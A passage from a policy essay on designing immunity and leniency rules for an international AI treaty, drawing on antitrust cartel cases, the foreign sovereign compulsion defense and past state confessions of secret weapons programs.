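An AI treaty could have a single marker held by the inspectorate. A firm would apply once, and every member state would have to honor its place in the queue and any immunity that followed. Alternatively, the treaty could link national markers. A firm that applied in any member state would keep that date in the others if it sent them short applications within 30 days. Patent law has a similar rule, under which an inventor who applies in one country usually has 12 months to apply elsewhere without losing the original date.

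Linked markers require less of governments because each keeps control of its own prosecutions, and they let a firm choose an authority it trusts. But each country could still interpret the application differently or refuse immunity at the end, so a developer with immunity in four countries could still face prison in a fifth.

Linked markers also give governments an incentive to backdate applications. If a Malaysian data-center operator confesses on Tuesday, a government that wants to protect its own developer could claim that the developer had applied on Monday.

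The single marker is the better choice because the first confessor needs to know that one application will protect it everywhere. Its main drawback is that a leak or mistake at the inspectorate would affect every country at once. If governments reject a single marker, linked markers would still be much better than separate queues, provided every country must honor the first date and accept a common panel's decision on immunity. Neither design would protect a firm in a country outside the treaty.

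The marker should cover a project, such as one model and all the chips, sites and companies used to train it. A developer that reported a run in one country and then found that the operator had also used chips in another would not need a second place in the queue. It should have to add such discoveries within 30 days, or it could hold a place for violations that a partner was ready to prove. (DHL would have failed this test too, since it took 11 months to mention road to the AGCM.)

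Thirty days is too long to wait for the most urgent facts, because a training run may last only 90 days. Within 48 hours, the developer should have to stop the run and disclose where the chips and copies of the model are. It could keep paying its bills and answering messages so that its partners don't notice anything. It could hand over the rest of the evidence within the 30 days. If it misses either deadline without good reason, the next party in the queue should take its place.

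An anonymous inquiry would be harder to arrange than in a cartel case. Thousands of firms might sell a product such as cement, but only one lab in a country might be able to carry out a very large training run, so a lawyer who asked about one could reveal the client. The inspectorate should answer such questions only through lawyers and keep no record of them. Better still, a lawyer could apply for a marker at once, with a guarantee that prosecutors could not use the application if someone else was already first.

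### Clocks and receipts

The inspectorate should accept applications at all hours and record their times on one clock. If offices opened at 9 a.m. local time, applicants in Beijing could file 13 hours before those in Washington in winter. Every applicant should get a receipt showing the filing time to the second.

To prevent backdating, each office that accepts applications could publish a cryptographic hash of its full list of applications every hour. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If an office later added an application to Monday's list, the list would no longer match Monday's code. The office would add a random number to the list before computing the hash, so nobody could work out what was on the list, or even whether it was empty.

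A firm should not be able to reserve a place with a hash alone. Otherwise, every violator could deposit the hash of a sealed confession each month and reveal the confession only if a partner came forward. Violators would have no need to race to confess first, because they would already be protected if a partner confessed. The office must therefore know who is applying and what they are confessing to when it issues the marker.

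### Keeping the application from the confessor's government

The most dangerous leak would be to the confessor's own government, which might have protected the violation. For an American or Chinese firm, the MIRI draft's information-sharing rule makes this leak almost certain. The treaty should exempt applications for immunity from that rule until inspectors have secured the site. Until then, only a few officials should know about an application, and the system should record each time one of them opens it.

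An inspection request could also give the secret away, because both governments would vote on a challenge inspection and each would learn which site the inspectorate suspected. Inspectors could disguise a visit to a registered site as one of their random inspections. Random inspections don't cover unregistered sites, so for those the inspectorate would need the power to act on a confession without a vote.

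The firm should keep no copy of its confession. Cartel members have long confessed orally, because American claimants could demand a written confession for use in a damages suit. The Commission now also lets them type statements directly onto its server, where they cannot copy or print the text. The 2019 directive similarly lets applicants submit statements without taking possession of them. An AI firm would need this protection from its own government too, since police could search its offices.

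Typing the statement on a foreign server is little use if the government monitors the firm's internet connection. A senior employee may have to make the statement in person, either abroad or during a routine visit to a building secured by the other side. Baker and colleagues suggest such visits for whistleblowers.

Confidentiality waivers need limits because a rival government could learn from training logs how to build the forbidden model. The confessor should be able to let prosecutors in every member state see the contracts, payments and names, while letting only the inspectorate's technical staff see the logs.

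If the secret gets out anyway, the confessor should keep its immunity even if somebody has destroyed the evidence. Otherwise a government could void the immunity by raiding the site before the inspectors arrived. The confessor would still have to show that its account was accurate and that it had not caused the leak. The time on its receipt and the inspectorate's access records would help it do so.

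## Getting foreign firms to confess

Keeping a confession secret protects the firm from its own government, but a firm will apply for immunity only if someone can punish it for staying silent. Foreign firms are harder to punish. If a Korean memory chip maker helped hide a data center in Malaysia, an American prosecutor could not send police to either country.

Competition authorities also need foreign firms to confess, and some have done so in international cartel cases. *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2000) reported that foreign firms were receiving American immunity in international cases at almost the same rate as domestic firms. Hammond credited leniency with exposing more international cartels in five years than search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. The earlier leniency policy, from 1978, had not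 exposed any. Hammond directed criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division, so he was promoting his own program, but he also knew its cases.

### How an authority reaches a firm abroad

American cartel law covers foreign conduct if the people involved meant it to have a substantial effect in the United States and it did. The Supreme Court set out this rule in 1993, in Hartford Fire Insurance v. California. Sellers who fix prices in a Taipei hotel can therefore face trial in San Francisco. But jurisdiction is worth little if the defendant can ignore the verdict, so authorities also rely on three practical threats:

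- Local assets. Investigators can search a subsidiary's offices, and a court can collect a fine from its bank accounts or unpaid invoices.
- Market access. A firm that refuses to pay may have to give up its customers in that country.
- Travel. An executive facing charges risks arrest on entering the country. In July 2011 American authorities arrested a Taiwanese car-lights executive who was only passing through Los Angeles airport, according to White & Case's *New Taiwan Fair Trade Act Amendments Pack Hefty 40-Fold Antitrust Fine Punch* (2012). Another executive charged in the case stayed in Taiwan.

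Even the United States reaches only some of the firms it could pursue. In a draft paper, *The Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, Connor and Miller (2010) count 128 firms that it punished for taking part in global cartels between 1996 and March 2010, and about 30 that apparently received immunity. Another 206 firms, 57% of the total, sold cartel products in the United States but received neither punishment nor immunity there. Possible reasons include weak evidence, small American sales and heavy penalties elsewhere. Other authorities convicted most of the 206, so an AI treaty would do better to let several members punish a firm than to rely on one.

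Steffen Brenner's *Self-disclosure at international cartels* (2011), which Marvão and Spagnolo (2018) cite in their survey *Cartels and Leniency*, examines which members of international cartels come forward. Individual cases show in more detail what a foreign firm that confessed was afraid of.

### Vitamins

From January 1990 to February 1999, the world's main vitamin makers fixed prices and divided up sales. The cartel affected more than $5 billion of American commerce, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999). Hoffmann-La Roche denied the vitamin cartel in 1997, during the citric acid case. By then the Antitrust Division was already investigating the cartel in secret and had told the company so.

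Rhône-Poulenc of France cooperated instead. In May 1999 the Department of Justice announced fines of $500 million for Roche and $225 million for Germany's BASF, while Rhône-Poulenc would pay nothing. Gary Spratling, then the Division's head of criminal enforcement, said that Rhône-Poulenc had supplied what prosecutors needed to crack the cartel. So about two years of investigation had not been enough to crack it without the company's help.

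Hammond concluded that Rhône-Poulenc confessed mainly because it feared a criminal conviction and a heavy fine. American courts could fine a company up to twice what the cartel had gained or its victims had lost, and the fines on Roche and BASF show how large these penalties could be. The company probably did not confess out of fear that its managers would go to prison, because they lived outside the United States and the American extradition treaty with France did not cover cartel offenses.

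Six senior executives from Roche and BASF, all Swiss or German citizens, went to the United States voluntarily and served prison sentences, although neither Switzerland nor Germany would have had to extradite them. Hammond thought they did not want to live as fugitives when Europe was becoming less tolerant of cartels. Their companies were also cooperating with prosecutors, which may have put pressure on the executives.

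The EU's competition commissioner, Karel Van Miert, called for very heavy fines and said the EU would probably impose its own by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EU May Fine Vitamin Firms in Price Fixing*. European officials could instead have treated the case as an American attack on their chemical industry.

### Liquid-crystal displays

Between October 2001 and early 2006, six Korean and Taiwanese companies met about once a month, mostly in Taiwanese hotels, to set prices for the panels used in computers and televisions. Samsung revealed the cartel to the European Commission and received conditional immunity on November 23, 2006, according to the General Court's *InnoLux v Commission* (2014). The Commission refused immunity to another Korean firm, LG Display. The US Department of Justice confirmed that one firm had received conditional leniency but did not name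 it. Customers suing the cartel identified it as Samsung.

So in Europe, the confession exposed the cartel. Investigations by the American, Japanese and Korean authorities became public in December 2006. CDRinfo's *Asian Panel Makers Facing Investigation of Price Fixing* (2006) reports that Samsung and the other panel makers denied the accusation on December 12. By then, Samsung had held its European immunity for 19 days.

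Samsung had recently been punished for another cartel. In November 2005 it paid a $300 million American fine for fixing the price of memory chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and in 2006 the first of its executives to plead guilty in that case agreed to prison sentences. The display cartel was still meeting when Samsung settled the memory case, so the company also risked "penalty plus", a harsher punishment for failing to report a second cartel when settling the first. Samsung has not explained why it confessed, but fear of a second conviction seems a likely reason.

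AU Optronics of Taiwan went to trial instead. The case against it was strong. After each meeting the companies wrote a report with target prices, and AU Optronics' American subsidiary used these reports to negotiate with Dell, Apple and Hewlett-Packard. The FBI eventually raided the subsidiary's Houston office. The company's president and several colleagues flew to the United States in August 2010 to answer the charges, and the court took away their passports.

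A jury convicted AU Optronics in March 2012, after an eight-week trial. The judge fined the company $500 million and sentenced its president and executive vice president to three years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan-Based AU Optronics Corporation Sentenced to Pay $500 Million Criminal Fine*. Prosecutors had asked for a $1 billion fine and ten-year prison terms, as Elias (2012) reports in *Taiwan co. fined $500 million for LCD price fixing*.

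AU Optronics argued on appeal that it had sold most of its panels to other firms around the world rather than directly to Americans. McKeown (2014), in *United States v. Hsiung*, upheld the convictions because the cartel's members had also sold directly into the United States, earning more than $600 million. She also held that a court could base the fine on the whole cartel's gains, which the jury had put at $500 million or more. The company could therefore owe far more than it had gained itself.

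European fines depended on each firm's own sales. The Commission counted panels that a firm sold in Europe and panels that its group built into products and sold there. For the Taiwanese firm InnoLux, these sales averaged €359 million a year. The Commission took 16% of that, multiplied it by 4.25 for the length of the violation, and added another 16% of average annual sales as a deterrent. It rounded the total of about €302 million down to €300 million. InnoLux owed this even though the cartel mostly met in Taiwan.

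The firms' home governments reacted differently. South Korea's competition authority fined Korean and Taiwanese panel makers about $180 million and fully exempted Samsung, according to Yulchon's *Antitrust Team Obtains Full Exemption from Sanctions for Samsung Electronics* (2011), an account by Samsung's lawyers. It may have helped Samsung that its confession hurt Taiwan more than South Korea. Taiwanese firms owed about €434 million of the €649 million in European fines, and South Korea's LG Display owed the rest.

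Taiwan had earlier closed its own investigation because it found no harm to Taiwanese consumers. When Europe imposed its fines, Taiwan's economics minister, Shih Yen-shiang, called Samsung's confession unethical and offered to help the Taiwanese firms. But he ruled out special limits on Korean imports for the time being, according to the Taipei Times (2010). A year later, Taiwan sharply raised its cartel fines and adopted a leniency program.

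### Trucks

The truck cartel coordinated prices in Europe for 14 years. APSE, a British association for local public services, reports that the European Commission's investigation began when MAN, a German company, applied for immunity, and that raids followed in January 2011. In 2016 the Commission fined Daimler €1.01 billion, DAF €753 million, Volvo/Renault €670 million and Iveco €495 million, according to CMS's *European Commission imposes record fines on truck producers after cartel settlement*. Without immunity, MAN would have paid more than €1.2 billion (European Commission, 2016), so it probably feared a heavy fine.

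MAN's owner, Volkswagen, was still exposed in the case. DW's *EU fines truckmakers over cartel* (2016) notes that Volkswagen also owned the Swedish truck maker Scania, which had refused to settle and could still be fined.

The truck makers were European, so this case is little evidence of how an authority could reach firms outside its territory. It is still relevant to a treaty because the Commission is an international body that can fine a German company without asking the German government. Germany had accepted that power by treaty long before anyone knew which companies would be fined. The inspectorate in the MIRI draft has no such power, and governments would probably be more willing to grant it before a scandal than during one.

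### Why home governments mattered

These home governments had not ordered the cartels and largely accepted foreign enforcement. The cartels raised prices for private profit, so confessing did not reveal state secrets or weaken national defense. Taiwan complained the most but did not stop its firms from paying fines or its executives from standing trial.

Rhône-Poulenc's decision would have been much harder if France had threatened to imprison the company's managers for talking, or had used a blocking law to stop them from sending documents abroad. The company would then have had to weigh an American fine against punishment at home. If a government silenced a firm, the case may never have come to light, so the known confessions probably make foreign enforcement look easier than it is.

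An AI treaty would also need a different legal basis for punishing foreign firms. Price fixing harms the customers who buy the product, wherever the sellers meet. But a model that a developer trains in secret and never sells may have no measurable effect on another country's market. Treaty members would have to agree that each could punish violations committed anywhere, as long as the violator had sales, assets or staff within that member's reach.

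The formula used for InnoLux would also produce small fines. A lab with €10 million in yearly European sales would owe only €2 million for a three-month violation. EU law already caps cartel fines at 10% of worldwide revenue. Basing the fine itself on worldwide revenue would make it harder for a large group to protect itself by putting its secret project in a subsidiary with no customers.

### Which AI companies have most to lose abroad

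Many companies in the AI supply chain depend on foreign customers as heavily as the panel makers did:

| Type of company | Foreign sales | Foreign suppliers | Staff within foreign reach | Threat likely to matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC | Most of its sales, especially to US chip designers | Dutch, Japanese and US machine makers | Engineers at plants in the US and Japan | Loss of customers and new machines |
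| Memory maker, such as Samsung or SK Hynix | Most of its sales | Machine makers in several countries | Sales staff and factory engineers | Fines and market exclusion |
| Equipment supplier, such as ASML of the Netherlands | Almost all of its sales | German and US parts makers | Service engineers in customers' factories | Market exclusion and arrest |
| Global cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Large | Asian chip and server makers | Staff at data centers in many countries | Closure or seizure of local data centers |
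| AI lab with customers worldwide, such as OpenAI | Large | Asian chip makers | Foreign offices and traveling researchers | Market exclusion and loss of chips |
| AI lab that sells at home and uses domestic chips | Small | Few | Mainly researchers who travel | Arrest abroad |

Cloud companies look like the most promising foreign confessors, because they have assets in many countries and may know which customers are using which chips. Foundries and equipment suppliers have just as much to lose abroad, but they would be good candidates only if they knew about a violation, such as when a foundry deliberately left chips out of the treaty's register.

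The travel threat also works differently for AI researchers than for sales executives. A researcher under indictment could no longer attend a conference or take a job in a treaty country, and some researchers would care about this much more than others. A government could also weaken the threat by keeping its researchers' passports, because someone who cannot travel does not fear arrest abroad.

The threshold of distrust rises as a developer's foreign exposure falls. Suppose the home government of the earlier developer, which had a gain of 30 and a 10% chance of outside detection, would not punish it. If foreign authorities can impose the full penalty of 100, the threshold is still 29%. If they can impose only 40, it rises to 57%. If the developer sells almost entirely at home and faces a foreign penalty of only 10, the threshold rises to 85%.

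### Separate American and Chinese supply chains

Developers with little to lose abroad are becoming more common in China. A Chinese lab could train a model on Huawei chips made by SMIC, China's leading foundry, in a state-owned telecom company's data center. The United States already restricts sales to Huawei and SMIC, so it has few further penalties to threaten them with.

China has a similar problem with American labs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so closing the Chinese market to them would cost them almost nothing. Their suppliers have more to lose there, but new chip factories in the United States will make it easier to build a mostly American supply chain.

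Export controls therefore make confessions harder to get later. They may slow a rival's progress, but they also push it to replace foreign suppliers, who could report it, with domestic ones that its government can more easily keep quiet. The controls may still be worthwhile, but a government that expects to negotiate a treaty should weigh the loss of potential informants when deciding whether to impose them.

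China's AI industry is still not fully separated from foreign suppliers and markets. SMIC uses foreign machines that need parts and maintenance, and Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia. ByteDance earns a lot of money abroad from TikTok, so a penalty based on its total sales could matter even if its AI lab served only Chinese customers. Samsung was in a similar position because its display business was only one part of a company that sold electronics worldwide.

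Countries whose companies deal with both the American and Chinese AI supply chains could contribute more to a treaty than their own AI industries suggest. For example, a Malaysian data-center operator that knowingly hides American chips for a Chinese developer needs foreign chips, foreign customers and a Malaysian operating license, so Malaysia and several other treaty members could punish it. If the developer moved the work to a Chinese operator with Chinese chips, perhaps none of the companies involved would stand to lose enough abroad to confess.

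## Dealing with violations that a government orders or protects

Foreign penalties deter a firm much less when its own government wants the violation to succeed. A government may not know that a lab is training a forbidden model, or it may know and tolerate the training run. It may also encourage the run with money and chips. In a state-directed violation, the government orders the run and threatens to punish the lab if it refuses.

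American antitrust law has rules for each of these situations, because governments sometimes support the cartels that their exporters form. The last column of this table is a judgment about AI violations, not a rule of law:

| Home government's role | How American antitrust law treats the firm | Could immunity still attract an AI firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know | Liable | Yes |
| Tolerates | Liable, because it could have obeyed both countries' laws | Yes, if foreign penalties are heavy |
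| Encourages | Liable, though a court or prosecutor may hold back out of respect for the other government | Sometimes |
| Orders | Has a defense if refusal would have brought severe punishment | Rarely |

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission give an example in their 2017 guidelines on international cases. Officials in three countries urge their producers to cut output of a commodity. One government then orders the cuts and threatens substantial penalties, while producers in the other two countries agree among themselves to match those cuts. American prosecutors could charge the producers who were only urged to cut output, but would accept the government's order as a defense from the others.

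### When a government gave the order

The defense of foreign sovereign compulsion protects a firm whose own government required the conduct it is accused of. It can also protect a firm that obeyed the government of a country where it was operating, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware held in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), the first American case to decide the question.

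Interamerican planned to refine cheap Venezuelan oil in New Jersey. Its owners included political opponents of Venezuela's government. In March 1960, after Interamerican had received three shipments, a Venezuelan commission told two American-owned producers to let no more of the country's oil reach the refinery. The commission could stop a producer from exporting if it disobeyed. Interamerican sued its suppliers for organizing a boycott and lost, because the court held that government compulsion was a complete defense.

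Venezuela had not published the order. The court relied on testimony from the producers' executives, supported by newspaper reports and the oil ministry's weekly bulletin. It also refused to consider whether the minister had the power to give such an order under Venezuelan law. An AI lab could use this precedent to defend itself by citing a spoken order from an official who had no authority to give it.

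Later courts and officials kept the defense narrow. The Third Circuit's *Mannington Mills, Inc., Appellant, v. Congoleum Corporation, Appellee* (1979) concerned a company accused of fraudulently obtaining vinyl flooring patents in 26 foreign countries. The court held that the defense requires a government order that was central to the violation and that the firm had no legal way to refuse. Government approval is not enough. The foreign governments had granted the patents, but none had forced the company to use them against a competitor.

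A firm also cannot use government action that it arranged as a defense. In a 1927 case that the Third Circuit discussed, American banks had asked for the Mexican legislation that helped them monopolize imports of sisal, a fiber used for rope. The Supreme Court still held them liable. A lab that asked its government to order a secret training run should lose that defense for the same reason, though prosecutors would struggle to prove who had suggested the run.

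The 2017 guidelines set three tests for the defense:

1. Refusal must expose the firm to criminal or other severe penalties. Prosecutors generally accept a formal statement from the foreign government, if it explains in detail how the government would have enforced the order.
2. The firm must be able to carry out the conduct entirely inside the country that gave the order. A foreign government cannot excuse a cartel in the United States by ordering firms' American subsidiaries to form it.
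3. The government must be using its powers as a government. A ministry that hires a lab under a contract is acting like any other customer, but one that threatens its managers with prison is not.

A training run in a lab's own data center in its home country could pass all three tests, but a run that needed rented chips in Malaysia would probably fail the second.

### Comity and the vitamin C case

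A firm that cannot prove compulsion may still benefit from comity, a court's deference to another state's law. Unlike compulsion, which has fixed requirements, comity involves weighing many factors. The Third Circuit listed ten, including the degree of conflict with foreign law, the effect on foreign relations, whether the court could enforce its order and whether a treaty had dealt with the issue. Prosecutors weigh similar factors before bringing a case. A firm deciding whether it needs immunity will therefore find the result hard to predict.

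The vitamin C case lasted 17 years, partly because American courts disagreed about how far to trust a foreign government's account of its own law. American buyers sued four Chinese exporters in 2005 for fixing prices and restricting supply. The exporters admitted they had coordinated but said their government required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in court.

The trial judge let the case continue. By the end of the trial in 2013, every defendant except Hebei Welcome and its parent company had settled. The jury found against these two, and the court tripled the damages. In 2016 an appeals court threw out the judgment because it considered itself bound by the ministry's explanation of Chinese law.

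The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on June 14, 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, the justices held that a court owes a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not accept it. The appeals court had ignored contradictory evidence. China had told the World Trade Organization it no longer administered vitamin C exports, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical* explains.

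The Second Circuit then examined the Chinese regulations itself, along with administrative documents and industry reports from the time. In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021), it concluded by two votes to one that China had required the exporters to collude, and it ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2022, according to SCOTUSblog.

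*Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham University law journal, calls the outcome a "grave precedent" for American victims of foreign cartels. The outcome also gives a firm that expects its government's help less reason to confess in exchange for immunity. The companies that settled had to pay, while the two that kept fighting with their government's help ended up owing nothing.

An AI treaty would make it riskier for a government to defend a lab by telling a court that it had ordered the lab's conduct. China could tell an American court that it had required a vitamin cartel, but a government that said it had ordered a forbidden training run would be admitting that it had broken the treaty. Some governments would leave their lab to face the charges alone. The lab could still try to prove the order with its own witnesses, as the oil producers did, and a judge might still dismiss the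 case to avoid a diplomatic dispute.

### The uranium cartel

Governments can obstruct a foreign investigation even if they only support the violation. *Unsolvable Conflicts*, a chapter in an American law casebook, describes how this happened with uranium in the 1970s. According to the chapter, foreign producers divided up sales in the rest of the world to survive after the United States closed its market to imported uranium. Several of their governments supported them. Prices later rose several times over, which was a disaster for Westinghouse, an American reactor maker that had promised to supply uranium to power companies at the old prices.

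A leak exposed the cartel in 1976, when documents from an Australian mining company, Mary Kathleen Uranium, reached the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which passed them on. American prosecutors began investigating, and Westinghouse sued 29 producers.

The governments responded by blocking access to the remaining evidence. In 1976 Canada made it a crime to release documents about its uranium marketing, and Australia passed a law that let its attorney general keep evidence from foreign courts. Laws like these, which stop people from giving evidence to foreign authorities, are called blocking statutes. Britain went further in 1980 with a law that lets British companies sue to recover part of the triple damages they have paid abroad.

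An offer of immunity even made it harder for Westinghouse to get evidence from Britain. Westinghouse had asked for British documents and witnesses, and the witnesses claimed a right not to incriminate themselves. The US Justice Department wrote that it would give them immunity and that their evidence was critical to its criminal investigation. In 1977 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated that letter as another reason to refuse the request, because the evidence was now wanted for a criminal investigation and Westinghouse had asked for it under an agreement that covered only civil and commercial cases. The court also held that Britain could refuse the request in order to protect its sovereignty.

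American courts disagreed about what to do next. A Chicago judge ordered companies to produce the documents even though foreign law forbade it. A New Mexico court would not order anyone to break foreign law, but told the companies to ask the governments concerned for permission. Prosecutors now take a firmer position. Under the 2017 guidelines, a blocking statute alone does not excuse a company from producing documents.

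After an 18-month grand jury investigation, prosecutors charged the American company Gulf Oil with a misdemeanor. Gulf did not contest the charge and paid a $40,000 fine. In 1980 an appeals court allowed Westinghouse's suit to continue. Australia, Canada, South Africa and Britain had all argued against it, but nobody claimed that these governments had ordered the producers to collude.

The uranium case is weak evidence about whether the producers would have confessed in return for immunity, because the American leniency program began in 1978, after the alleged conspiracy had ended. But it shows that a confession could have put a producer in conflict with its own government, even if that government had not ordered it to collude.

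### Why immunity fails when the state is behind the violation

A government that orders a training run will not prosecute the lab for obeying, so immunity at home is worthless to the lab. Only foreign penalties remain, and the compulsion defense makes them less certain. The developer in the earlier example stood to gain 30, faced a penalty of 100 and had a 10% chance of outside detection. Suppose the whole penalty would come from abroad, and the developer sees an even chance that a foreign court will accept its defense. The average penalty after detection then falls to 50, and the threshold of distrust rises from 29% to 50%.

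The home government may also treat the confession as a crime. In China, supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreign organizations is punishable by up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests, which could easily include training logs. Its 2021 Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A lawyer might argue that an international inspectorate is neither, but few engineers would risk their freedom on that argument.

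American law would put someone who confessed in similar danger. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, passing defense information to a foreign government can bring life in prison or death. Export rules can require a license to send technical data abroad or to show it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A 2016 law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a crime, but only if they go to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials, not to international inspectors.

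A treaty should exempt reports to the inspectorate from all these laws. The exemption would help an engineer whose government respected the treaty and did not know about the run. But a government that is secretly breaking the treaty may ignore the exemption or charge the engineer with something else. In the two-party model, if retaliation harms the confessor more than half as much as the penalty for silence would, confessing is worse than staying silent at any level of distrust.

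The state also controls the evidence. It can put the chips on a military base, classify the training logs and refuse to let the engineers travel. If it hears about a confession before inspectors arrive, it can move the chips and claim that the confessor is lying. Inspectors who need the government's consent to visit may never be able to disprove this.

Immunity is more likely to work when the government only encourages the violation. The lab then has a weak defense abroad and cannot be sure that its government will protect it. Officials may deny everything and punish the lab to show that they respect the treaty. The lab would want a written order to protect itself, which officials would be reluctant to give. An inspectorate could exploit this conflict by offering immunity to any lab that reports official pressure before starting the forbidden work.

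### Asylum and relocation

An engineer who can leave the country no longer has to rely on promises from its prosecutors. A treaty could extend the MIRI draft's offer of asylum and safe transit to accomplices. In the United States, a 1949 law already lets the CIA quickly bring in up to 100 people a year, including immediate family, for national security reasons, outside the normal immigration rules.

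But asylum cannot help an engineer who is unable to leave. The state that ordered the violation also controls the border, so it is unlikely to honor a promise of safe transit. The engineer's family may still be at home, and bringing several relatives out at once could reveal the plan. Escape does not guarantee safety either. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described the country's weapons program to a London newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

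Asylum therefore works best for people who already travel or work abroad, and the inspectorate should move an informant's family before it acts on the confession. An engineer who escapes can reveal where a data center is, and may bring records, but cannot stop the training run or hand over every copy of the model. A company cannot seek asylum. Its buildings, chips and most of its staff would stay behind.

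### Penalties on foreign subsidiaries

If a government protects a developer, other treaty members could still fine or close the developer's foreign subsidiaries, but the parent company may move its assets out in time. In the uranium case, nine foreign producers refused to appear in court, so the judge ruled against them by default. In January 1979 he temporarily barred them from moving more than $10,000 out of the United States without notice. Within hours of receiving the order, Britain's Rio Tinto Zinc told its subsidiaries to send as much money as they could to Canada, and about $3.2 million left the accounts of one American subsidiary, Atlas Alloys. Atlas later wrote hundreds of checks to its Canadian parent, many of them for slightly less than $10,000. The judge eventually required his approval for every transfer.

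A treaty could prevent this by requiring large developers to leave a deposit in other member countries before they do business there. A developer with €2 billion in foreign sales might deposit 5% of that, or €100 million. The authorities could then collect at least part of a fine before the parent company could move its money.

But the home government could repay the fine or threaten the managers with something worse. Penalties on subsidiaries therefore punish silence without making confession safe. They may work better on the subsidiary's own staff. An engineer in Singapore who maintains the parent company's training software may have good evidence, and is much harder for the parent company's government to arrest.

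### A treaty term that abolishes the compulsion defense

Treaty members could agree that a government order is no defense to a violation. This would stop a government from protecting its firms in a foreign court, as China did in the vitamin C case. The agreement would also matter in a comity decision, because one of the Third Circuit's ten factors is whether a treaty has dealt with the issue. In the United States, Congress would probably have to write the rule into law. In the flooring case, the Third Circuit refused to let a company sue under two patent treaties because neither gave private parties that right without further legislation.

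The main objection to the rule is that it could punish people who had no real choice. The Delaware court feared that, without the defense, companies facing such orders would have to choose which of two countries to do business in. An engineer who disobeys may go to prison. One possible compromise comes from the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War. Defendants who had followed orders were still responsible for their actions, but the judges could reduce their punishment.

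An AI treaty could bar companies from using a government order as a defense but still let individuals cite one to reduce their punishment. It could also give a company immunity from all treaty penalties if it reported the order at its first safe opportunity. A company that stayed silent for years and revealed the order only when sued, as antitrust law allows, would get neither the defense nor immunity.

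The rule is worth having because it has few drawbacks and makes foreign penalties more credible. It should most affect firms whose governments encourage a violation but are reluctant to admit it. It cannot protect someone who confesses from arrest at home, so it would rarely produce a confession from a lab under close state control.

### Suppliers in third countries

The best remaining candidates for immunity are foreign companies that have no obligations to the violating government. In the earlier example, a Malaysian operator hides chips for a Chinese developer. Even if Beijing ordered the violation, Malaysia could protect the operator if it confessed. The records are in Malaysia, and an order from Beijing would not be a good defense for work done there. The same reasoning applies to a Canadian data center that secretly helps an American lab.

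Most large suppliers depend on the violating government in some way. The producers in the Interamerican case belonged to American companies, but they obeyed Venezuela because it controlled their right to export its oil. Other suppliers also refused to sell to Interamerican without Venezuela's permission, even after Interamerican tried to buy through a company in the Bahamas. A Malaysian operator that gets half its revenue from Chinese customers may be just as cautious. A small shipping company with no business in China could be a better informant if it knows what it is carrying.

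A reward could replace some of the business a supplier would lose by confessing. The inspectorate should also let the supplier confess to an authority outside both its home country and the violating state, because its home government may depend on trade with that state and not want to hear the confession.

A fully domestic project would have no foreign suppliers who could report it, so inspectors should find out which foreign parts and services each country's AI industry cannot easily replace, and make sure the companies supplying them know how to apply for immunity. If a state needs no foreign suppliers, the inspectorate will have to rely on intelligence and inspections instead.

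## Offering relief to states that confess

If a government ordered a violation, its labs and suppliers may never dare to confess, so the other treaty members have to make an offer to the government itself. AI offers no precedents for this, but since 1993 at least five governments have admitted to secret work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons:

| State | What prompted the confession | What others had promised | How complete it was | What followed |
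|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Doubts about its nuclear declaration | Nothing specific | Inspectors could account for the weapons-grade uranium | No penalty |
| Iraq, 1995 | Defection of the man who had run its weapons programs | An end to the export ban once it had disarmed | Large, but late and widely disbelieved | Sanctions, then invasion in 2003 |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, threats, talks and a seized shipment | Better relations | Nearly complete on nuclear work, but it hid some chemical weapons | Most US sanctions ended within a year; foreign intervention in 2011 |
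| South Korea, 2004 | A new duty to report, and inspectors' questions | Nothing specific | Several omissions | Criticism, but no referral to the Security Council |
| Syria, 2013 | Threat of US air strikes | No strikes if it gave up its chemical weapons | Seriously incomplete | More chemical attacks, then US strikes in 2017 and 2018 |

### Confessions prompted by new inspections

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and took them apart before telling anyone. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling in February 1990, according to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but did not disclose the weapons for another 20 months.

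By then, according to the Belfer Center, long-standing claims about a weapons program had led the IAEA's members to ask the agency to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors had also found apparent discrepancies in the uranium figures for two enrichment plants. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons on March 24, 1993, to put the country's treaty promises "above doubt", The Independent reported.

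This confession was easy to make because South Africa had already given up the weapons, and building them had not violated the treaty, which it joined only afterwards. South Africa destroyed the program's documents in the week before the announcement, but inspectors could still check its account because the enrichment plant's operating records survived. They examined many thousands of these records and concluded that the plant could have made about as much weapons-grade uranium as South Africa had declared.

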